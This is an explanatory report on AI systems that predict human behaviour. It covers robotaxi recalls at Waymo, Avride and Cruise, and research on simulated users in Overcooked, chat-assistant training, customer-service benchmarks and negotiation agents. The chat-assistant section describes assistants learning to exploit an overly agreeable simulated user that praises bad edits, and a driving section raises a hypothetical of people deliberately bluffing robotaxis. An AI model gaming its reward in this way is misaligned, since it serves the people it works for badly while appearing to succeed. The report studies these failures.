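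The bus and pickup cases involved predicting how vehicles move more than how people choose. The bus driver decided to slow down, but the software's mistake was about the bus's joint. The cases are relevant here because a planner uses a wrong prediction the same way whether it concerns a vehicle or a person. The second collision in Phoenix is also a small example of a shared model causing the same error twice, since both cars ran software with the same defect. Two human drivers would be less likely to make the same mistake about the same truck within minutes.

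### A new predictor and an old rule about buses

Waymo's next prediction recall was closer to a failure to predict people. Its cars have features that prevent them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet had received it by mid-September. Some cars then began to stop, or fully stopped, for a school bus but drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Drivers must wait at these signals because children may be crossing.

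Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an interaction between the two parts of the software. With the new prediction method, the system sometimes determined that the waiting car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so the planner moved the car, as the older features required. Waymo did not publish the predictions, but the software most likely mistook a bus that was letting children off for one that was trying to leave.

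The features that made cars give way had caused no known problem of this kind before the predictor changed. The new predictor may well have been more accurate on average, but as in Swamy and colleagues' merging experiments, its effect on the chosen plan was what mattered. One type of mistake now triggered a rule that made the car drive past a stopped school bus. A company that replaces its predictor therefore has to test it together with the planner, including the planner's unchanged rules.

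The first event Waymo later linked to the defect happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they prioritised staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. As described, the update corrected how the planner used a prediction, but it is unclear whether the prediction itself improved. Such a fix should work even when the prediction about the bus is wrong.

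*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) says that the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. Waymo said it believed that its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, among others, and has not yet determined the cause.

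In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had been adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported the fix complete. Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's had recorded six. In one of the Austin violations, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo responded that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

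The change of predictor may explain many of the incidents in autumn 2025, but probably not all of the later ones. Waymo's engineers traced the problem to one faulty kind of prediction in October 2025, but the same behaviour could also have had other causes.

### Lane changes made "with high confidence"

Avride is a smaller company whose cars carry passengers in Dallas through the Uber app, with a human operator in the driver's seat. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the case, describes videos of Avride cars changing lanes into the path of other vehicles or directly into them. It finds that the driving may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Other Avride cars failed to slow for vehicles ahead or hit stationary objects that partly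 blocked the lane. Errors in predicting human behaviour cannot explain the crashes into stationary objects.

Avride recalled 223 vehicles that August. The company acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that its software could merge or veer into an adjacent lane without properly yielding to a vehicle there. It attributed this to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the system could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". A manoeuvre could begin with too little warning for the operators to take over.

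The company did not name the predictor as the cause or explain what the system was confident about. The system would make merges like these if it overestimated how readily other drivers make room, as happened in Mustafa and colleagues' simulated on-ramp, but also if it failed to detect the other vehicle or misjudged its speed. The public documents do not show which of these happened.

Avride made three software updates, which had reached every car by 27 April 2026. They limited sideways manoeuvres, restricted the lanes a car could move into, and blocked lane changes when the system identified a potential conflict. A further update, still being installed in August, warns the operator of a possible collision. Like the restricted sets of plans that Arumugam and colleagues analysed, these limits have a drawback. They will prevent some safe merges, though Avride published no figures on how many.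 Avride responded to the investigation by saying that incidents had steadily declined relative to mileage, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

### What the filings leave out

| Recall | Vehicles | From first known event to completed fix | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | 80 | 33 days | Prediction, among other things |
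| Cruise, articulated bus | 300 | 2 days | Not specified |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | 32 days | Not specified |
| Waymo, school buses | 3,067 | 56 days | Priority given to staying stopped |
| Avride, lane changes | 223 | 4 to 5 months | Limits on manoeuvres |

None of these recalls proves predictor exploitation. Proof would require a record of the plans the planner compared, the predicted reaction to each, and evidence that the planner chose its plan because of an error in the predicted reaction. The companies published none of this. Exploitation is also an unlikely explanation for the collisions with the bus and the pickup, because the cars were only following another vehicle. It fits Avride's merges better, because a car that changes lanes has chosen that plan over the obvious alternative of staying in its lane.

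The companies also did not state in their recall reports what kind of model made the predictions, though some of the software may have contained a foundation model.

Recall reports are a poor guide to how often predictions fail. Nearly all of these reports followed a crash or a citation, and a wrong prediction that only makes a car wait too long is unlikely to lead to a recall. Companies also have some discretion over what to report. Cruise filed its 2022 report after NHTSA suggested that filing was the right way to inform the public, and described its 2023 report as voluntary.

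Not every robotaxi recall was due to a failure of prediction. Waymo said in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they either gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognize the zone.

### A police officer lost from view

Waymo issued two more recalls in November 2026, and it is unclear whether the faults count as errors of prediction. One concerns intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, after which something temporarily obstructed the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the defect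 as cars not staying stopped for hand signals. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet, and Waymo completed the software update on 6 November.

Neither account mentions a predictor. To obey a hand signal, a car mainly has to recognize it and apply the rule that it overrides the traffic light. Once the officer is out of sight, however, the car has to estimate whether the officer still wants the order followed. The recall is therefore somewhat relevant to prediction, but it is not evidence that a model of human behaviour failed.

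With the articulated bus, Cruise's software relied for too long on an estimate about something that was out of view, while Waymo's appears to have dropped an instruction too soon once the person who gave it was out of view. A general rule to trust old observations more, or less, would have helped in one case and done harm in the other. How long an observation should be trusted depends on what was observed, because a bus can brake within a second, but an officer's order to stop normally holds until the officer changes it.

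The other November recall covers cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Rivers counts 11 such incidents between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then suspended freeway trips nationwide. One incident that drew attention at the time did depend on understanding people. A Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to try to pass a police rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back.

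In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes first encountering a police car swerving with its lights on. The manoeuvre was confusing, but Hogan slowed down anyway, assuming it was not a signal to speed up. A person can work out what the officers want from their behaviour, even without knowing the procedure. A predictor trained on ordinary traffic has seen few examples of it, so the robotaxis' failure is probably a case of distribution shift, although Waymo has not published its diagnosis.

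### Drivers who mislead the car

Hogan describes driving as a social activity, in which people wave one another through a stop sign or drive along the lane marking to signal an aggressive merge. Predictors have to rely on such cues, but a person can give a cue without acting on it. In Cruise's 2022 crash, the other driver sped along a right-turn lane and then went straight. The prediction was wrong, and the planner stopped the car in a dangerous place, though nothing suggests that the other driver meant to deceive anyone.

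Someone could also do this on purpose. Hogan asks what would happen if a person who is not a police officer waved a robotaxi through a red light. The scenario is hypothetical, and none of the recalls above involves a confirmed case of deliberate deception. It still deserves attention because a robotaxi fleet is easier to learn about than a population of human drivers. Human drivers vary in how they respond to a bluff, so another driver cannot tell in advance who will give way. If every car in a fleet runs the same software, anyone who discovers what makes one yield can expect the others to yield too.

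The simplest way to take advantage of a cautious car, without any deception, is to cut in front of it and rely on it to brake. Making the cars more assertive would reduce that advantage, but assertiveness was one of NHTSA's complaints about Avride. A car that sometimes refuses to give way also relies on predicting that the other driver will back down, the same prediction that caused so much trouble in the lane merge. For a passenger service, losing a few places in traffic is usually less serious than getting that prediction wrong.

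### The crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo's vehicles appear to be much safer overall than human drivers. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, reported more than 100 million fully autonomous miles and a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. Rivers notes that by September 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, which would be a twentyfold reduction. Brady (2025), reporting for NPR, cited independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers, though these predate the 95% figure.

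NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. But recall reports alone would give a misleading impression of the risk, because they list failures but not the miles driven safely between them.

Crash rates per mile have the opposite weakness, because a fleet can have an excellent average while its predictor fails regularly in one uncommon situation. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. The 12 school-bus citations fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. An error that rare would hardly affect an average over all driving, and since it caused no collisions, it would not appear in the crash statistics. The risk to a child getting off a bus depends on how often a car drives on after meeting a stopped school bus, and Waymo's recall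 report does not include that figure. Cruise's count of left turns has the same problem. Engineers therefore need error rates for particular situations as well as for the whole fleet.

### One model behind driver, simulator and critic

Waymo's December 2025 account also describes the system's central model, which the company calls the Waymo Foundation Model. One part reacts quickly and combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Another part is a vision-language model, which handles images and text. Waymo trained it with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and then on its own driving data, to interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. Both parts feed a component that predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car.

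This is closer to a full foundation model than the traffic-only predictors discussed earlier. It also brings prediction and planning closer together, since one component both forecasts other people's behaviour and produces the car's candidate paths.

Waymo adapts the model to three jobs: a driver that controls the car, a simulator that generates traffic in which the driver can practise, and a critic that evaluates the driving and looks for problems. For each job, Waymo trains a large "teacher" model and then uses it to train a smaller "student" that runs fast enough for practical use.

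A separate validation layer on board the car checks the paths that the driver produces. It can catch a plainly unsafe path, whatever its cause. How well it protects against a wrong model of human behaviour depends on how it judges safety. If it checks only whether the path will hit something, it may approve a path past a stopped school bus while no child is in the road. If it has to judge whether another car will brake, it needs a prediction of its own. Waymo calls the layer separate, but the foundation model supplies some of the signals for validation. The company has not published enough detail to show whether one mistake in the model could cause the driver to produce an unsafe path and the layer to approve it.

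The cars also learn in advance, which the first section called background planning. The driver practises in the simulator by reinforcement learning, and the critic searches records of real autonomous driving for poor decisions. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driver on them, and tests the result in the simulator, where the critic checks that the problem is gone.

Real driving records from robotaxis partly solve the problem of the 1,000 gaps, where people chose their merges using cues that the sensors missed. A robotaxi decides from what its own sensors detect, so a log of its merges avoids this hidden selection, as long as the log preserves everything the planner used. Waymo reports that its autonomous mileage now far exceeds the manually driven data it once relied on. The logs still contain no data on manoeuvres that the car never attempts.

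In 2026 Waymo introduced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Engineers can replay a recorded drive with a different action, for example to check whether the car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so the simulator can simulate situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered.

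In such a replay, the simulator has to supply the other driver's response, because the car yielded on the real drive and nobody knows what the other driver would have done otherwise. If the simulated people are too accommodating, going ahead will look like the better choice, and driving software trained on many such replays will learn to push forward where real people do not make room. Waymo has not reported that this has happened, and it tests its software extensively before release. Realistic images of the street do not guarantee that the simulated people react realistically, and only encounters with real drivers can show whether they do.

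## Partners trained on simulated people and tested on real ones

An agent trained only with simulated people depends heavily on how realistic they are. Researchers can measure how much this matters by training several agents that differ only in their simulated partners, then pairing each agent with real people. Few have done so, because trials with people are slow and expensive. Two such experiments, one on a cooking game in 2019 and one on chat assistants in 2026, had similar designs. Except for one planner in the cooking game, all the agents described below used their models of people during training, which is called background planning.

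### Two cooks in one kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns both players 20 points. The game has five kitchen layouts. In one, the main difficulty is avoiding collisions, while in another neither player can serve a soup alone.

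At the time, the best game-playing programs learned by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play had produced programs that beat experts at Go without playing against a person in training. Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to explain why this success should not carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, a program that plays as if its opponent were perfect earns 3 points if that is true and 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the program chooses a move that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but if the partner makes a mistake, they both get 1.

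The team recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each layout, split the recordings into two halves, and used behaviour cloning to train a separate human model on each half. Agents practised with one model, and the other stood in for a real person in the tests. This made it harder for an agent to score well by relying on its practice partner's quirks. The held-out model was still an easier test than a person would be, because both models came from the same method and the same group of players.

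Self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves and far worse when paired with the held-out model. Agents trained with the cloned model by reinforcement learning did much better with the held-out model than self-play agents did, though not as well as agents trained with the held-out model.

In two of the layouts, the researchers also tested a planner that queried a human model during play and searched for a nearly optimal sequence of moves. It did well when it had an exact model of its partner. When it planned with the cloned model but played with the held-out one, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. To keep the search manageable, the researchers had made the planner and the human models always take their preferred action, so a pair that returned to an earlier position would repeat the same moves. The RL agents used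 an equally flawed model of their partner but coped better, probably because their training partner sometimes varied its moves, so they had to learn how to respond to unexpected ones.

Sixty people then played all five layouts online, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the cloned model scored highest in three layouts and about as well as its best rival in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. The researchers excluded games in which people mostly tested the agent's reactions by getting in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The researchers did not test the planner with people, so it is unclear whether a real person would have broken its loops by trying something else.

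The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would only go round in one direction, and kept colliding with their partner until the partner gave way. The agent trained with the cloned model used both pots and could either lead or follow. But people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the held-out model could not do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why the gap between the two kinds of agent was smaller with people than with the held-out model. Testing with a simulated partner can therefore make an agent look either worse or better than it will be in use.

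Another possible explanation is that the cloned model behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent may have benefited from meeting more varied situations, whether or not they resembled human play. The researchers thought this unlikely, partly because agents that had practised with a population of different partners also did badly with people. But that population was a weak test of variety, because it contained only three agents, which had the same network design and learned together. Later experiments with language models return to this question.

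### Chat assistants that differ only in their practice partner

By 2026, many researchers were training chat assistants with RL against user simulators, most of which were general language models told to play a user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training makes an assistant better for real users. They trained several copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulator.

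All the simulators in the main experiment were versions of the same 14-billion-parameter language model. The role-playing version received a goal, such as turning a website into a PDF, and instructions to act like a person who starts with vague requests and occasionally makes mistakes. The team used behaviour cloning for the fine-tuned version, training the model further to reproduce what users had written in about 269,000 logged conversations with older ChatGPT models. Each assistant trained in roughly 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five exchanges, and two other language models scored each conversation for how well the assistant had served the user's goal.

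The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better reply and continued the conversation from there, for at least five turns.

Practising with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that partner from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when people compared it with the untrained assistant, it won 50.6% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so the training had no detectable benefit. The assistant that had practised with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained by role-play.

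Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and attentive to the conversation, though some found its responses too long or too literary. Participants liked the thoroughness of the role-play-trained assistant but often called it stiff and heavy on bullet points.

The comparison with people has one complication. The role-playing simulator in that study wrote its own opening messages, while practice with the fine-tuned simulator always began with a message from a real user. Suh and colleagues separated these effects on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply and other language models mark it against a checklist. They added two intermediate simulators:

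| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant on WildBench |
|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 59.9% |
| The same, with varied personas | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% |

The personas included an impatient user and a careless typist. Real openings account for about a third of the 13-point difference between the first and last rows, and personas account for a little more of it. The remaining difference, about seven points, presumably comes from the simulated user's later messages. Nobody tested the assistants from the two middle rows with people.

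The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, and there was no significant difference in mathematics and coding. This makes sense because success on a problem with one correct answer depends less on how the user responds.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator, by rewarding it for single replies to recorded real conversations. On WildBench, it beat every assistant trained with a role-playing user and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. This method has an advantage on WildBench because the test takes the same form as the training. Even so, the result suggests that training with an unrealistic simulated user can be worse than training without one.

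### The user as part of the environment

In RL, a transition function is the rule that determines which situation follows an action. In a board game, the transition function includes the rules for moving pieces. In a chat, the situation is the conversation so far, and what comes next depends on what the user writes. The user is therefore the environment's transition function. If oₜ is the conversation up to the user's latest message and aₜ is the assistant's reply, the next situation is:

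oₜ₊₁ = (oₜ, aₜ, uₜ₊₁), with uₜ₊₁ drawn from P(u | oₜ, aₜ) in training and from Q(u | oₜ, aₜ) in use.

As in the driving examples, P is the human model and Q is the real person. A role-playing language model tends to write the most predictable next message, which makes the transition function nearly deterministic. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant that has practised only with the role-playing model has learned to handle just a narrow range of the conversations it will have with real users.

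Differences in predictability compound over a conversation. Suppose there is always one obvious follow-up message, which the role-playing model sends 95% of the time and a person sends 50% of the time. A conversation with five user messages contains four follow-ups, so about 81% of practice conversations (0.95⁴) would follow the obvious path throughout, compared with about 6% of real ones (0.5⁴). The assistant would train mostly on a kind of conversation that few people have.

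Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how far such errors can mislead a developer:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max × Σ (H − i) δᵢ, summed over turns i = 0 to H − 1.

J_real is the average total reward an assistant earns with real users, J_sim is the same for simulated users, R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty in one turn, and H is the number of turns. The error δᵢ measures how much the simulator's replies at turn i differ in distribution from people's. The formula multiplies each error by the number of turns left, because a wrong reply early on can change everything after it. If the error is δ at every turn, the sum is δH(H + 1)/2, which is 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten. The same roughly quadratic growth applied to the black-box driving model of Swamy and colleagues. The formula describes a worst case, and errors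 may build up less in real conversations because a user can correct a misunderstanding.

The assistant can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an assistant proposes a bad edit to a document. A real user would reject it, but an overly agreeable simulator accepts it and compliments the assistant. If the reward depends on that approval, RL makes bad edits more likely. This is predictor exploitation during training. The danger is even greater for agents rewarded for changing people's beliefs, because an agreeable simulator is easy to persuade.

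Some of the evidence from Suh and colleagues fits the idea of a narrow training region well. They compared two of their assistants, one trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the other with a role-playing simulator after real openings. When the assistants conversed with the fine-tuned simulator, the gap between their scores widened as the conversations went on. When they conversed with the role-playing simulator, the gap stayed about the same. In the study with people, the better assistant's lead also tended to grow over successive turns. These results do not establish that a wider range of replies explains the advantage, because the fine-tuned simulator is also harder to please and its messages are more like those of the people in the tests.

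### How simulated customers differ from real ones

The clearest measurements of what simulated users get wrong come from customer service. The τ-bench benchmark tests an agent on airline and retail requests, normally from a language model playing the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in the same 165 tasks with the same agent.

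When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's turns. It used a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of turns, while people did so in 15.3%. The study also included much newer models, and simulators were generally too cooperative and too uniform. Better general-purpose models were not reliably better at imitating customers.

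In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code, plus the order number if the customer has it. The human participant typed just a name and ZIP code. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in complete sentences and explained that it did not remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the human took eight.

Customers like this make an agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A company that tested only with simulators would overestimate how well its agent would do with people. If it also trained the agent with them, the agent would get little practice at the hard part of the job, getting missing details from someone who answers in two words.

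Telling a simulator to behave more like a person is not a reliable fix. Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions based on their findings and tried them on 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini as the customer. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people in those tasks. But the share of turns expressing uncertainty, which had been close to the human rate (7% against 6%), rose to 13%. An overall index of similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Chen's simulated matchmaking customers had a similar problem. Many became reluctant in the wrong conversations, and an instruction to be impatient does not specify which customers lose patience or when.

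The human data are also limited, because the participants lived in the United States and were acting out a written task, with no flight to miss and no money at stake. Customers with a real problem may well be less patient than they were, in which case the study understates the gap.

### Changing the partner after training

In a cross-simulator test, developers train an agent with one simulator and test it with another. Carroll's held-out model was an early version of this. Suh and colleagues did it systematically, and obtained the following average scores out of 100:

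| Simulator used in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-play | Trained with role-play, real openings and personas | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real openings and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

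Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulators are easier to satisfy than others. When the role-playing simulator plays the user, the assistant trained with it scores 88.5 and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scores 88.7. When the fine-tuned simulator plays the user, their scores differ by 9.6 points. A developer who tested each assistant only with the simulator it was trained with, as earlier studies did, would have missed this difference.

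The bottom row shows the strictest test. The researchers based its simulator on a later collection of conversations, mostly with newer GPT models, and removed any that overlapped with the first collection. No assistant had trained with this simulator. The assistant trained on the original fine-tuned simulator kept its score, while the one trained with personas lost a further 3.5 points.

In this case, the cross-simulator test ranked the assistants in the same order as the trial with people, though that trial covered only three of them. The test is cheap, so it is worth running before any trial with people. But agreement between simulators can mislead when they share a fault. If every simulator is too polite, an assistant that cannot handle rude customers will pass with all of them. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues warn that agreement across simulators cannot replace a check with people.

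### Larger simulators and better data

Suh and colleagues tested whether a more capable model would improve their best role-playing simulator. They replaced the simulator's model with a newer one of the same size, and then with one of 32 billion parameters. The resulting assistants won 60.0% and 63.3% of WildBench comparisons with the untrained assistant, compared with 61.3% before. None of the differences between these three rates was significant. A stronger model writes more fluently, but the role-playing users were not unrealistic because they lacked fluency.

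Larger simulators did produce better assistants once the simulators were fine-tuned on data from real users. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, with most of the gain coming between 14 and 32 billion. Even the smallest fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant than the 32-billion-parameter role-player did, so the data mattered more here than model size.

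The results of Zhou and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite. Their 31 simulators included four that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or to sound human. The best of the four scored 67.2 on the similarity index, against 76.0 for the best general-purpose model and 92.7 for groups of people compared with one another. One of the four, UserLM-8B, was trained on chat logs from the same source as Suh's simulator. On τ-bench it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

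The two findings are compatible. τ-bench gives the simulated customer a detailed role with facts and constraints, and small models trained on casual chat have trouble following it. Chat logs also contain few examples of people trying to change a flight within an airline's rules. Suh and colleagues expect their simulator to do poorly on τ-bench for these reasons. Fine-tuning on human data is therefore most promising when the data come from people doing the same kind of task, but for many tasks nobody has collected such data yet.

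A fine-tuned simulator can also become less accurate as the new assistant trains with it. The simulator has learned how people respond to particular older assistants. As RL changes the new assistant, its conversations move away from those in the logs, and the simulator has to extrapolate. This is a form of plan-induced shift, and the assistant may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

Suh and colleagues suggest starting each practice conversation partway through a real one and simulating only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But the assistant may then not learn to do things that help later in the conversation, such as asking a clarifying question. Another option is to release the improved assistant to some real users, record what they write and retrain the simulator on it. Carroll and colleagues had proposed the same remedy for Overcooked. It deals with the problem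 directly but requires a regular supply of human conversations, and the simulator was meant to avoid the expense of collecting them.

### Harder users and more varied users

If human data are scarce, developers might instead make their simulated users more difficult, hoping that an agent trained with them will cope with whatever real people do. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in October in *Not Every User Says It All*. They took a cooperative simulated customer and replaced some of its sentences with the word "inaudible" before the agent could read them. This changed only how much information reached the agent, not the customer's goals or knowledge.

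Training with ordinary RL on messages with missing sentences did not make the agent better at handling them. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, an agent trained with the full messages succeeded 53.9% of the time. When the researchers hid each sentence with a probability of 40%, its success rate dropped to 41.2%. An agent trained under those same conditions succeeded 39.2% of the time. Mixing easy and hard customers, or making them gradually harder, gave no improvement beyond the variation between runs.

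The agents struggled to recognize which missing detail mattered. On a second benchmark, ToolWOZ, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask for clarification five times as often after a hidden sentence, but barely changed their success. The researchers then revisited 150 points where a hidden sentence appeared to contain something the agent needed. A single request to repeat the sentence recovered 41% of the loss, or 25% in the 105 cases that passed a closer check.

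Bao and colleagues therefore had the agent write down, before each action, what the task required, what was still missing and how it was trying to fill the gap. Their training method used these notes to compare what different attempts did in the same situation. On ToolWOZ, this raised the score of the smaller of two agents from 72.0% to 76.8% with customers whose sentences were often hidden. The study had no human participants, only simulated customers. The simulation also marked where sentences were hidden, which real people do not do when they leave something out.

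In *MIMESIS*, from the same month, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried to make the simulated user more realistic. They trained a simulator on human conversations, including a set in which people had explained why they sent each message. They also trained it to show 13 behaviours they had found in real users, such as changing the requirements partway through or refusing to clarify. They then tested agents with nine other models playing the user, none of which had served as a training partner. Agents that had practised with the simulator did better with all nine than agents that had practised with GPT-5.5, averaging 29.54 against 26.10.

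That is a broader cross-simulator test than Suh's, and its results point in the same direction. However, the main experiments did not pair the trained agents with people, so it is unknown how much of the improvement would carry over. Phan and colleagues do compare simulated customers with real ones on τ-bench. They report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading commercial models played the customer. Zhou and colleagues had reported the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If the figure comes from that earlier trial, part of the gap is due to the change of agent.

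*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, May 2026) did include a trial with people. The researchers used an automated search to develop a program that writes persona instructions for simulated users. The search favoured programs whose simulated users resembled real ones in features such as message length and expressions of frustration, and together covered the range of real behaviour. Judges who did not know which users were simulated took the new simulated users for human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as the standard ones. In live conversations with people, agents fine-tuned on interactions with the new simulated users had 23% higher task success than the default baselines.

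Although the handwritten instructions failed on τ-bench, instructions alone can therefore make a simulator more useful if developers select them by comparing the resulting conversations with human ones. Chopra and colleagues selected for realism and variety together, so their result doesn't show whether variety alone would have been enough in Overcooked. Even with instructions selected this way, the people in a simulated population can still be too similar to one another.

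A relatively small trial with people can show that a training method achieves nothing. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard cases from each domain. Suh and colleagues paid each participant $10, or about $2,830 in total, for the trial that showed the role-play-trained assistant's shortcomings.

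## Negotiating against a simulated opponent

Unlike most people who ask a chat assistant for help, negotiators have a reason to hide the worst deal they would accept, which is what the other side most needs to predict. An agent can try to compensate by simulating the other side before each offer, or by practising against a simulated opponent before the negotiation. Researchers published systems of both kinds in 2026, but tested them almost entirely on other language models.

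### Five drafts and a simulated reply to each

The system in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (February 2026) queries its opponent model at decision time. It plays the same bargaining game repeatedly with the same opponent. In the main game, a seller whose product cost $43 to make negotiates with a buyer who can spend up to $63, and neither knows the other's limit. A deal divides the $20 difference between them, and without a deal both get nothing. Each negotiation lasts at most ten messages.

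Before each message, the agent reviews transcripts of the earlier negotiations and generates five strategies, such as proposing a fair split or matching the other side's concessions. It drafts a message and a price for each. A second language model, playing the opponent, reads the same transcripts, summarizes how the opponent tends to behave, and answers each draft. The agent's own model then replies, and the two models continue until the simulated negotiation ends. The agent sends the real opponent the draft that earned the highest simulated profit.

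The method adapts fictitious play, a procedure from game theory in which a player counts how often the opponent has made each move and picks the best response to those frequencies. Counting doesn't work for conversation because people rarely repeat a message word for word, so the method uses an opponent model instead.

The system raised the reward of Alibaba's Qwen3 by 10.0 points as a buyer and 18.5 as a seller, compared with the same model answering directly. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only about 3 points in either role. Across three models and two games, each with two roles or turn orders, the system beat all the alternatives in 11 of the 12 combinations, though sometimes barely. Having a model judge the five drafts without simulating anything gained Qwen3 almost as much as a seller (18.1 points) but much less as a buyer (4.1). With Google's Gemini, going from four drafts to ten raised the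 gain only from 12.1 to 12.7 points, while the text the model had to process and write rose from about 11 to 29 times the original amount.

All the opponents were language models. Some used published techniques for learning from earlier rounds, and some used the same simulation method as the agent. As transcripts accumulated, the agent's simulation of its opponent got better at picking the draft that would have worked best against the real opponent. This is encouraging, but a language model may be much easier than a person for another language model to imitate.

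The paper also proves a limit on the error in the simulated profits. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, then for any fixed way of playing:

|V_sim − V_real| ≤ Σ εₕ, summed over the opponent's remaining turns.

Here V is the expected reward, and εₕ is the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any group of replies at turn h. With five turns left and an error of 0.05 at each, the estimate is off by at most 0.25. The errors only add up because a negotiation gives its reward once, at the end. In Wang and colleagues' bound for chat assistants, they grew roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

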